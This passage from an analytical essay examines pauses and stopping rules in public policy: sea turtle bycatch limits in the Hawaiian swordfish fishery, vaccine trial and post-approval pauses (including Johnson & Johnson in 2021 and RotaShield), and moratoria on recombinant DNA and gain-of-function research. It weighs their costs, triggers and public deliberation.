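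The council argues that closures disrupt the swordfish supply and that the risk of a closure unsettles the market. But if the fleet rarely reaches the limit, as the council also says, the limit does the fishery little harm in most years. The fleet caught between 8 and 11 leatherbacks a year from 2022 to 2025, and had caught 8 by 27 May 2026.

Both rules remain in force. According to Samoa News' *WestPac advances sea turtle actions*, the council decided in September 2026 to prepare an amendment. It plans to take initial action in December and make a final decision in March 2027. The council asked for an analysis of the trip limits' economic effects and of whether crew training that began in 2024 has improved the condition of released turtles. The limit of 16 is also a condition of the 2019 biological opinion, so the service would have to revise the opinion to change the limit.

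### Did foreign boats catch more turtles?

When Hawaiian boats stop fishing, American buyers may turn to foreign swordfish. Foreign fleets typically catch more turtles for the same amount of fish, so the switch could cancel out the benefit of a closure or even increase the total number of turtles caught.

Rausser, Hamilton and colleagues (2009), in *Unintended consequences*, treated the closure of 2001 to 2004 as a natural experiment. Hawaiian boats sell their catch fresh, so they compared US consumption of fresh and frozen swordfish before and after the closure. Fresh swordfish imports and the total catch in the eastern Pacific both rose. They estimated that the closure led to 2,882 additional turtle deaths worldwide. Chan and Pan (2012), in *Spillover effects of environmental regulation for sea turtle protection*, also found strong leakage in the waters where the Hawaiian boats fish, with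 foreign catches rising as US catches fell.

Scorse, Richards and King give the main reply in *The Market Transfer Effect in the Hawaiian Longline Fishery* (2017). Earthjustice funded an earlier version of the paper. They argue that foreign fleets would have expanded even without the closure. Spain's fleet received about $2.4 billion in subsidies between 2000 and 2006, and mad cow disease had pushed European consumers from beef towards fish. They also argue that if the closure had caused the increase, foreign catches should have fallen after Hawaii reopened, but Spain's average yearly catch in the eastern Pacific rose from 4,802 tons during the closure to 8,204 tons between 2005 and 2013. They add that Spanish boats fish a separate swordfish stock in the south-east Pacific, so they would not have caught the fish that Hawaiian boats left behind.

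The estimate of 2,882 depends on attributing the extra foreign catch to the closure, so the evidence on subsidies makes it doubtful. The other two arguments are weaker. Foreign catch was growing, but the closure could still have made it larger than it would otherwise have been. Hawaii's fishery also reopened with fishing effort capped at less than half its historical level (Chan and Pan, 2015, *Spillover Effects of Marine Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection*), so foreign fleets did not face full competition from Hawaii again. And leakage through trade can happen without swordfish migrating, since an importer can buy fish from any ocean.

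If foreign boats replace some of the swordfish that Hawaiian boats would have caught, a closure can increase the total number of turtles caught. This leakage does so when the share replaced is greater than Hawaii's turtle catch per ton of swordfish divided by the foreign boats' turtle catch per ton. If the two rates were equal, foreign boats would have to replace the whole lost catch to cancel the closure's benefit. But if Hawaii's new gear then cut its loggerhead rate by 90 per cent and foreign boats changed nothing, replacing just over 10 per cent would be enough to increase the number of loggerheads caught. Hawaii's progress in protecting turtles therefore reduced the amount of leakage needed to make later closures harmful.

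In the 2020 rule, the service acknowledged that a closure might increase imports. But it did not count turtles caught by foreign fleets as an effect of the Hawaiian fishery because it found no evidence that the link was "reasonably certain", although Pan worked at the service's own science centre. Scorse and colleagues recommend helping foreign fleets adopt Hawaii's hooks and bait, which would protect turtles whether or not closures cause leakage.

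## Vaccine trials and the 2021 Johnson and Johnson pause

During a vaccine trial, one suspicious illness can stop the injections under a rule written beforehand, and they resume only after an independent safety board recommends it, without public deliberation. Once a vaccine is in general use, no number of illnesses stops it automatically. US officials used their own judgement when they paused the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine in April 2021, after six cases of a rare clotting disorder. They let it resume ten days later, after an expert committee had debated the evidence in public.

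### Pausing rules in a trial

Johnson & Johnson's *Clinical Protocol VAC31518COV3001 Amendment 3* (2020) describes a trial of about 40,000 adults, half of whom receive a saltwater placebo. The trial starts with about 2,000 people aged 18 to 59 and about 2,000 aged 60 or over, all without conditions that make severe Covid-19 more likely. Vaccination in each age group then stops until the safety board has examined the first three days of data. The board would therefore see a common, severe reaction before the company injected tens of thousands of people.

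In these opening stages, vaccination also pauses if a participant dies and doctors cannot rule out the vaccine as the cause. It pauses too after a single serious illness that doctors attribute to the vaccine, or a single case of severe allergic reaction or widespread hives with no other explanation.

A threshold of one case works only because the protocol counts just the illnesses that doctors link to the vaccine. Suppose one adult in 2,000 is admitted to hospital each week for reasons unrelated to the trial. The first 4,000 participants would have about two such admissions a week, so a rule that counted them would pause the trial almost as soon as it began. Because doctors decide which illnesses count, the indicator already depends on their judgement.

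The doctor at the trial site must report a related illness to the company within 24 hours. The company's medical monitor then consults an internal safety council and decides whether a pause is warranted, so the company could in principle let its own trial continue. The main protection against this is the data safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who can suspend vaccination even if none of the listed events has occurred.

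The board also reviews unblinded data, which the company's trial team cannot see, and can tell whether the person who fell ill had the vaccine or the placebo. Neither the participants nor the doctors treating them know who received the vaccine. After a pause, injections may resume only after the board recommends it in writing. The company passes the recommendation to regulators, and the doctors running the trial sites pass it to their ethics committees. A regulator may still keep the trial closed in its own country.

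### How long the 2020 trials stayed paused

AstraZeneca, which developed its vaccine with the University of Oxford, paused its trials worldwide on 6 September 2020 after a participant developed an unexplained illness. An independent committee reviewed the safety data, and each country's regulator then decided whether trials could resume. British trials had resumed by 12 September, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *AstraZeneca resumes COVID-19 vaccine trials in the UK; awaits regulators elsewhere* (2020). Brazil gave permission the same day for injections to begin on 14 September, according to the University of Oxford's *Brazilian trial of Oxford vaccine resumes*. South Africa, India and Japan followed in that order, according to AstraZeneca's *COVID-19 vaccine AZD1222 clinical trial resumed in Japan*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was the last to give permission, on 23 October,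 according to the University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020).

Johnson & Johnson paused its own trials on 12 October 2020 because of an unexplained illness in one participant. On 23 October Johnson & Johnson (2020) announced that the safety board had recommended resuming and that the company, having consulted the FDA, was preparing to restart in the US. Brazil's regulator allowed the trial to resume on 3 November, according to The Peninsula's *Brazil allows J&J to resume trial of COVID-19 vaccine* (2020).

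| Trial | Country | Cleared to restart | Days since the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | UK | By 12 September | 6 |
| AstraZeneca | Brazil | 12 September | 6 |
| AstraZeneca | US | 23 October | 47 |
| Johnson & Johnson | US | 23 October | 11 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Brazil | 3 November | 22 |

The FDA took almost eight times as long as the British regulator to review AstraZeneca's vaccine and came to the same conclusion. The US does not seem to be consistently slower, since it was ahead of Brazil a few weeks later. The longer review was not necessarily wasteful, because the suspected illness was serious. Doctors diagnosed three participants in AstraZeneca's trials with transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, according to the review article *COVID-19 Vaccination and the Rate of Immune and Autoimmune Adverse Events*. Investigators judged two of the cases unrelated to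 the vaccine because one patient had undiagnosed multiple sclerosis and the other was in the control group.

The public learned very little about Johnson & Johnson's case. The company normally announces a halt ordered by a regulator, but not a pause it starts itself. On 30 October 2020 its adviser Jerald Sadoff told the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, that "automatic stopping rules" had applied because the trial was in its opening stage. He also said that the board saw no link between the vaccine and the illness. When a representative of the American Medical Association asked for the patient's age, Sadoff would say only that it was a younger person. Pink Sheet's *Lack Of Details On J&J COVID Vaccine Trial Safety Pause* reports that several people at the meeting thought such secrecy would damage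 confidence.

Sadoff's reasons were patient confidentiality and the blinding of the trial. Both are good reasons to keep a trial board's discussion closed, but blinding no longer applies once a vaccine is in general use, because people know whether they have had it.

### Why a warning signal does not stop a vaccine

Even a large trial will usually miss a very rare reaction. If a vaccine harms three people in a million, a trial that vaccinates 20,000 has a 94 per cent chance of recording no cases. Johnson & Johnson's trial gave a faint hint of a clotting risk. By March 2021, it had recorded clots in the veins of 11 vaccinated people and 4 on placebo. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in the same direction about 6 per cent of the time. The European Medicines Agency approved the vaccine that month and listed clots as an important potential risk.

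After approval, US regulators collect reports from doctors and patients in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. They also search insurance and medical records for conditions that occur more often than expected. *Safety of Ancestral Monovalent BNT162b2, mRNA-1273, and NVX-CoV2373 COVID-19 Vaccines* describes one such system for children, which applied the maximised sequential test to 15 conditions every month. If the count for a condition crosses the statistical limit, researchers call it a signal and investigate while vaccination continues.

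The main reason not to attach a halt to the limit is that the comparison is crude. The paper calls it a rapid screening method with limited control for other causes. Its expected rates, for instance, came from 2019 and 2020, and many people avoided doctors in 2020, which would make a normal rate in later years look like an increase. Testing many conditions at once also produces false alarms. If each of 15 independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 54 per cent. A needless halt on a stock exchange stops trading for 15 minutes, but a needless halt to vaccination in a pandemic leaves people exposed to a disease that may kill them.

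Researchers followed the usual sequence in investigating the heart inflammation that sometimes follows the Pfizer and Moderna messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* recounts that individual reports from Israel and the US first suggested the problem in young men. Researchers then compared the number of cases with the number expected and ran further analyses planned in advance. The US did not pause either vaccine. By the end of June 2021, there had been 497 reports of the inflammation in adults after about 141 million second doses, or 3.5 per million, according to *Use of COVID-19 Vaccines After Reports of Adverse Events*.

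Researchers can also check the method for false alarms by tracking a condition that the vaccines have no plausible way of causing. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, which covers more than 43 million people, included a bowel condition for this purpose. A signal for that condition would have pointed to a fault in the data or the expected rates. The study found signals for heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines in people aged 12 to 64.

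### Ten days in April 2021

By 12 April 2021, Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which had been in use for about six weeks. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Their symptoms began 6 to 13 days after vaccination. One had died and another was in critical condition, according to a transcript of the officials' briefing published by Rev (2021).

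On 13 April the CDC and the FDA recommended a pause. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) explained that hospitals needed to know about the clotting disorder because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients. This reason had little to do with the size of the risk. The statement said that the pause would last until the advisory committee had reviewed the cases and the FDA had reviewed that analysis. Officials had set a restart condition on the first day, although no rule had required a pause at six cases.

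The committee met in public on 14 April but did not reach a decision. Members heard about a seventh case, in a 28-year-old woman, and about more than 100 similar cases in Europe and the UK after AstraZeneca's vaccine. The committee could have recommended limiting Johnson and Johnson's vaccine to certain groups, but most members wanted more data first (Medical Xpress, 2021). One member, the physician Keipp Talbot, argued that the US could wait because it had good alternatives (Healio, 2021).

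On 20 April the European Medicines Agency reported a possible link between the vaccine and the clots, according to *Thrombotic events and COVID-19 vaccines*. By 21 April US reviewers had confirmed 15 cases after 7.98 million doses, 13 of them in women under 50. The known rate had doubled in eight days, from 0.9 to 1.9 cases per million doses, although almost nobody was receiving the vaccine. Some of the new patients had been vaccinated shortly before the pause, and doctors who now knew what to look for probably recognised others.

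When the committee met again on 23 April, it had estimates of how a million doses would affect each group over a month, compared with no vaccination. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports the figures.

| Per million doses | Women 18–49 | Women 50+ | Men 18–49 | Men 50+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 hospital admissions prevented | 297 | 2,454 | 272 | 2,821 |
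| Intensive care admissions prevented | 56 | 661 | 51 | 760 |
| Covid-19 deaths prevented | 6 | 394 | 6 | 471 |
| Clotting cases expected | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The choice was easy for people over 50 but much closer for younger women. Three of the 15 patients had died, so seven clotting cases would mean one or two deaths, compared with six deaths prevented. The table also compares the vaccine with going unvaccinated, but a 35-year-old woman who could book a Pfizer appointment for the same week had no need to accept the clotting risk. Women in their thirties had the highest rate of any age group, at 11.8 cases per million doses.

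A second model estimated the nationwide effect over six months, assuming mRNA vaccination continued. Resuming the Johnson and Johnson vaccine for all adults, at half the earlier pace, would prevent between 586 and 1,435 Covid-19 deaths and cause about 26 clotting cases. Resuming it only for people over 50 would cause two clotting cases but prevent only 54 to 257 deaths, partly because fewer vaccinated people means more transmission. Local health departments also said they were using the single-dose vaccine for people who were hard to reach twice, including homeless and housebound people.

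The committee voted 10 to 4 to recommend the vaccine for all adults again, with one member abstaining because of a conflict of interest. The four opponents said afterwards that they wanted stronger language about the risk to women under 50. The pause ended the same day, and the FDA added a warning about the clots to the vaccine's fact sheets.

Cases kept accumulating, and in December 2021 the committee revised its advice to prefer the mRNA vaccines for all adults (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022, *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). In May 2022, with 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the Johnson and Johnson vaccine to adults who could not have another one or would otherwise refuse vaccination. It revoked the authorisation in June 2023 at the company's request. By December 2021 other vaccines were plentiful and far fewer people depended on a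 single-dose one, so the later decisions do not make the April vote a mistake.

### Vaccination and trust after the pause

The share of Americans willing to take the Johnson and Johnson vaccine fell from 49 per cent before the pause to 19 per cent by 19 April, according to polls cited by MacNeil and colleagues. Uptake also appears to have stayed low. Americans received about 8 million doses in the six weeks before the pause, but only about 4.7 million more by early July, roughly a third of the earlier weekly pace. Demand for every Covid-19 vaccine was weakening by then, so the pause cannot account for the whole decline.

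Officials worried more that people would reject all vaccines. In one poll in the committee's papers, 40 per cent of respondents said they were more likely to be vaccinated than a month earlier, but in another, about half of unvaccinated respondents said the pause had made them less likely to accept a vaccine of any brand.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, had better data for separating the pause's effect from earlier trends. They surveyed 89,083 US internet users between 30 March and 13 May 2021 and tracked the share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant or opposed. That share was rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. The slowdown at the start of the pause was not statistically significant, and the survey showed no sign of the acceleration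 that critics had feared.

Much of the rise in hesitancy among unvaccinated people may have come from keen people getting vaccinated and leaving the group, rather than from people changing their minds. The unvaccinated share of respondents fell from 68 to 61 per cent over the same weeks. After a rough correction for this, hesitant people's share of everyone surveyed changed very little, from about 42 per cent before the pause to 43 per cent during it and 40 per cent afterwards.

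Some groups did react, although the average does not show it. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling but rose during the pause, then levelled off. After reading a short description of the pause, 64 per cent of unvaccinated people who distrusted the CDC said it made them less willing to take a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine, compared with 22 per cent of those who trusted the agency. About a third of all respondents said the pause had increased their trust in safety monitoring, and 40 per cent said it had made no difference.

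Such answers need caution, because someone who was never going to be vaccinated can still say the pause put them off. In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) also relied on asking people how they would otherwise have felt. The trend data are more convincing, although only 5 to 7 per cent of the people invited took part, and they reported intentions rather than vaccinations.

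### What the open meetings added

A closed panel could probably have reached the same medical conclusion, since work groups that do not meet in public did the detailed analysis, in five sessions during the pause, and presented it to the committee. But a closed panel might have announced only that the benefits outweighed the risks. The open meeting made public the separate figures for younger women and the recorded dissent of four experts who thought the warning too weak, both of which a woman could use in deciding between vaccines. In October 2020, by contrast, even the government's own vaccine advisers could not find out the patient's age.

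Salmon and colleagues suggest that openness helped keep public attitudes from worsening. This is plausible, but they had no pause with closed deliberations to compare it with. Open committee meetings also did not guarantee that patients heard the result. In a follow-up survey of 1,845 people who said they had received the vaccine after the pause, 17.5 per cent reported getting no information about the clotting risk.

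The public could watch the decision being made but had a limited part in it. Most of those who voted were medical experts, though weighing a few young women's lives against those of a larger number of mostly older people is not a purely medical question.

### The cost of ten days

The CDC modeled only the period after the restart, but its results allow a rough estimate of how many deaths the pause could have caused. At the earlier pace, Americans would have received about 1.6 million doses in ten days. In the six-month model, each million doses prevents 60 to 146 deaths. If everyone who missed a dose had gone without any vaccine for six months, the pause would have led to roughly 100 to 240 additional deaths and prevented about four clotting cases.

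Most people did not have to wait that long. If they had all been vaccinated ten days late, closer to 10 to 25 lives would have been lost, because the average dose in the model protects someone for about three of the six months. Many could also switch to an mRNA vaccine immediately. The delay was worst for the homeless and housebound people for whom health departments had reserved the single-dose vaccine.

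In return, doctors learned not to give heparin and women learned of their risk. Three of the first 15 patients died and six of the next 45, but these are too few people to show that treatment improved. Health agencies could also have alerted hospitals without a ten-day halt. The stronger argument for waiting is that the committee knew of only seven cases on 14 April, too few for a usable estimate of the risk by age, and had enough by 23 April, when it knew of 15. Losing 10 to 25 lives is still a lot to accept for better information, and whether it was justified depends on how many people would have lost confidence if the injections had continued.

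### RotaShield, a pause that became permanent

In 1999 the US suspended another vaccine, RotaShield, after 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The vaccine, which protected infants against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, never returned to use. A few vaccinated infants had developed intussusception in trials, but the numbers were too small to be statistically significant. Regulators therefore approved the vaccine in August 1998, listed the condition on its label and arranged to search incoming reports for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

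By 7 July 1999, officials had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, in infants given the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield, and they suspended vaccination. As in 2021, they had not set in advance the number of cases that would trigger a pause. A national study comparing infants with and without the condition then confirmed the danger. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield on 15 October, and the advisory committee cancelled its recommendation two weeks later. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* puts the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, more than 30 times the rate of clotting after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

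The withdrawal was easy to defend for American infants, who could usually get hospital treatment for diarrhoea, but the balance of risks and benefits was very different elsewhere. Rotavirus killed about 400,000 children a year worldwide, according to *Intussusception among infants in Tanzania*. With some 130 million births a year, that is about 30 deaths for every 10,000 children. A vaccine that prevented only half of these deaths would have saved about 15 lives for each case of intussusception it caused.

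Two replacement vaccines were licensed in 2006, after trials large enough to exclude a risk as high as RotaShield's. Later studies found one or two extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants in some countries, according to *Childhood Intussusception*. *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria* attributes a worldwide delay in rotavirus control to RotaShield's withdrawal. The number of deaths the delay caused is uncertain, because nobody knows how well RotaShield would have worked in poor countries or how quickly they could have bought it. The US committee was responsible for weighing risks to American children, and health officials from the countries where most rotavirus deaths occurred had no vote on it.

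## Pauses in genetic and pathogen research that waited for public review

Unlike the US officials who paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six patients fell ill, the biologists who suspended some genetic experiments in 1974 knew of nobody who had fallen ill from the work. The 1974 pause and several later ones in the United States had a restart condition, usually a review of the risks, but no indicator or threshold.

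### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different organisms, and to copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments until the hazards were better understood. The group also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to write safety guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

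That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. NIH released its guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4.

Nearly everyone at Asilomar was a scientist. A few lawyers spoke and journalists listened, but nobody represented laboratory technicians or people living near the laboratories. The participants understood the risks better than anyone else, but many of them wanted to do the experiments.

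### The Cambridge moratorium and its citizens' board

Harvard University planned a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and a local weekly published an exposé of the dispute over it. The city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. Professors and deans from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology testified in a crowded City Hall, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

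At a second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium, which it later extended by three months. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, the two strictest levels. Lower-risk work could continue.

The council also voted to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board and asked the city manager to organise it. Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. The manager rejected this because it would tend to set the members against each other, according to a memo from the City of Cambridge (1976). The manager chose local residents with no part in the research, including an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun and a structural engineer. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, sold heating oil. This process let one official shape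 the membership, whereas some later citizens' panels have drawn their members by lot.

The board had to decide whether P3-level research might harm public health in the city, and to examine the NIH guidelines and their containment methods. The task was narrow enough for part-time volunteers, but it left out wider questions, such as whether scientists should alter living things this way at all.

The board worked from August until it reported on 5 January 1977. It heard scientists on both sides and held one session as a mock court, where they could question each other. It recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the NIH guidelines, with some extra restrictions. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, praised its work. Wald told The Harvard Crimson that the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself".

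The moratorium was due to end two days after the report. The Harvard Crimson reported that week that Mayor Alfred Vellucci, an outspoken opponent of the research, argued this left too little time and wanted another three months. In February the council wrote the board's proposals into law. *City Council Approves DNA Research* (Dalton) reports that the ordinance allowed experiments up to the P3 level using specially weakened bacteria and barred any that needed stricter containment. It also created a five-member Biohazards Committee to oversee all recombinant DNA work in the city. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three former board members advising that committee in December, so it could draw on some of what the board had learned.

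Historians have mostly judged the board favourably. The historian Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University presented it as evidence that lay people can judge a technical dispute, but he had been a member himself. Wald and Meselson both praised the board, which is better evidence because at least one of them must have disagreed with part of the result. The board added restrictions of its own and gave residents a say that they had not had at Asilomar, though a sceptic could object that it largely endorsed rules scientists had already written.

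Several other local governments passed their own moratoria or ordinances. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA over a few years, but none became law, so the NIH guidelines remained the main national rules. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, which suggests that local oversight did not drive the research away.

### The federal funding pause of 2014

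Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is routine, but in public debate the term usually means work that makes dangerous viruses more contagious or more deadly. Supporters of this work hope it will help scientists recognise a coming pandemic earlier and prepare vaccines and drugs. Critics fear that a modified virus could escape and start a pandemic.

The dispute became public after two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. In January 2012, leading researchers in the field announced a voluntary 60-day pause. It lasted a year, and they ended it after three of them argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). As at Asilomar, the scientists decided when their own work could restart.

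The government intervened after a series of safety lapses in 2014. Federal laboratories shipped live anthrax samples that they should have inactivated, discovered forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with deadly bird flu. These incidents showed that even leading laboratories made serious mistakes, although none involved gain-of-function research.

On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government paused new funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more easily spread through the air among mammals. The pause would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had led to a new policy (U.S. government, 2014). The planners mainly had scientists in mind for this process. Members of the public could comment but had no decision-making role like that of the Cambridge board.

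The pause stopped existing contract work, but researchers with existing grants were only asked to stop, according to answers the U.S. government (2014) published in November. The head of an agency could exempt research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". NIH first identified 18 projects that might be covered. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the number of paused studies at 21 and said that 10 of them had received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Almost half of the paused studies therefore restarted before the deliberation ended.

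At first the pause also stopped some work it was not meant to cover. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher, told the government's advisers that her order from NIH included projects for tracking flu viruses already in circulation, according to WGBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). The November answers made clear that such tracking should normally continue. When a rule halts research based on its likely results, officials have to predict those results, so they can easily halt too much or too little.

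### What the reviewers could not measure

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, led the deliberation. The full board met in public five times between October 2014 and January 2016, according to a working paper by NSABB (2015). The National Academies held two public symposia, and NIH commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid and a risk assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific. The board committed to debating its draft recommendations in public and recording any substantial dissent.

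According to *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), Gryphon spent eight months on the assessment. It covered accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits, and ran to about 1,000 pages. Its main weakness was a lack of data on how often laboratory accidents happen, so Gryphon could estimate how much more dangerous an accident would be with a modified virus than with a natural one, but not how likely either accident was.

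Suppose a modified virus is five times as likely as the natural strain to cause a pandemic, a relative risk of five. If the natural strain has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one each year, the modification adds four in a million. If the natural strain's chance is one in 10,000, the modification adds four in 10,000, a hundred times as much. For a pandemic that would kill a million people, the expected number of extra deaths would be 4 a year in the first case and 400 in the second.

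The result also depended on the natural strain Gryphon chose for comparison. For pandemic flu it used the 1918 virus, which was already so dangerous that no modification appeared to increase the risk greatly. NSABB pointed out in the draft of its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) that a milder strain would have made the same research appear to add more risk. The board treated increases of five to ten times as substantial but thought a doubling was probably within the margin of error.

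The normal rate of accidents was unknown, so nobody could have set a sound numerical threshold for starting or ending the pause. The board suggested that the government consider collecting data on laboratory incidents, and in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, two Gryphon researchers, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), called for basic research on laboratory safety.

NIH did attach a numerical trigger to one grant during this period. The grant supported coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, which NIH had decided the pause did not cover. If a modified virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the unmodified one, the researchers had to stop and report it to NIH. This was a true freeze trigger, but the people whose work it would stop were responsible for reporting the result. Growth in a laboratory culture is also only a rough guide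 to danger in people. (NIH has said that the viruses in this project were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have produced it. Epstein finds no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory.)

### From pause to project review

NSABB approved its recommendations unanimously on 24 May 2016, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*. The White House published guidance for federal departments in January 2017, and the health department adopted its own review process on 19 December. NIH then ended the pause at the agency with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Epstein notes that the pause technically continued for any department without a review process like the health department's.

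Officials expected the public deliberation to take six months and writing the policy to take three, but each stage took about 19 months. Half of the three-year pause therefore came after the deliberation had finished, while officials turned its recommendations into rules.

Under the new process, NIH could not fund a project likely to produce a highly contagious and highly virulent human pathogen until a panel in the health department had reviewed it. The panel considered eight criteria, including whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the potential benefits justified the risks, and whether researchers could answer the same question with a safer method.

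By Epstein's count, the panel reviewed only four proposals in about seven years. It approved two with changes and rejected one, and NIH funded only the parts of the fourth that did not involve such pathogens. Eleven studies halted by the 2014 pause had received no exemption, but only two of them reached the panel, which approved both. Researchers had presumably changed or abandoned the others.

Epstein also cites a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might produce such pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the process may have missed much of the research it was meant to cover.

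Critics had found the process too weak from the start. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that it did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called it a small step forward, but thought researchers could easily show that no safer method would answer their question, because they could ask something that only a dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, such as whether one strain could evolve to spread between mammals. Lipsitch also wanted the moratorium to cover privately funded work.

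Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University would have kept the pause until the new process had been shown to work, and he wanted agencies to publish their experience with it (in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). NSABB had recommended a public advisory body to review policies, but not individual experiments. The public could therefore follow the debate about the rules much more easily than the decisions made under them.

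Researchers who had lost time thought the pause had gone on too long. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the 2012 bird flu studies, had warned at the outset that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and drugs. "We will never be able to satisfy critics who call for 'zero risk,'" he told NPR (2014). When the pause ended, Paul Duprex of Boston University said that colleagues' work had been held up and that nobody knew whether the stalled experiments would have advanced the field.

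Both complaints have merit, because the wait was long and the safeguards that followed were weak. A shorter pause with mandatory reporting of laboratory incidents might have served both sides better.

### The suspension that began in 2025

A stricter federal policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that required the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". The research could not restart without a new policy, but the order did not require public deliberation.

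The deadline of 2 September 2025 passed without a policy. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and officials released it on 28 July.

The policy bans federal funding for research that is likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. Borderline projects may proceed if an independent review body finds that they fall outside the ban. The pause is now permanent for research that the ban covers. Privately funded research is exempt, but institutions that receive federal money must report such work.

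Scientists must also stop immediately if their work may have crossed into the banned category, and report it within 24 hours. This resembles a freeze trigger, but it depends on a judgement rather than a number. Under the policy, a result counts as possible if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and two experts could easily disagree about whether a likelihood is non-trivial. A scientist who fails to report can lose federal funding for up to five years, which gives researchers a reason to stop early in doubtful cases.

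The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of gain-of-function research, welcomed the policy's reliance on case-by-case judgement, because no list can anticipate every dangerous experiment (Wain-Hobson, 2026, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories could hamper the response to future outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead of a ban, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

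The suspension continued under the new policy. Borderline projects must wait until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the review body, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The review body was due by 18 October 2026. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 120 days in one passage (17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (16 January 2027). In early September, 16 months after the order, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the projects as paused.

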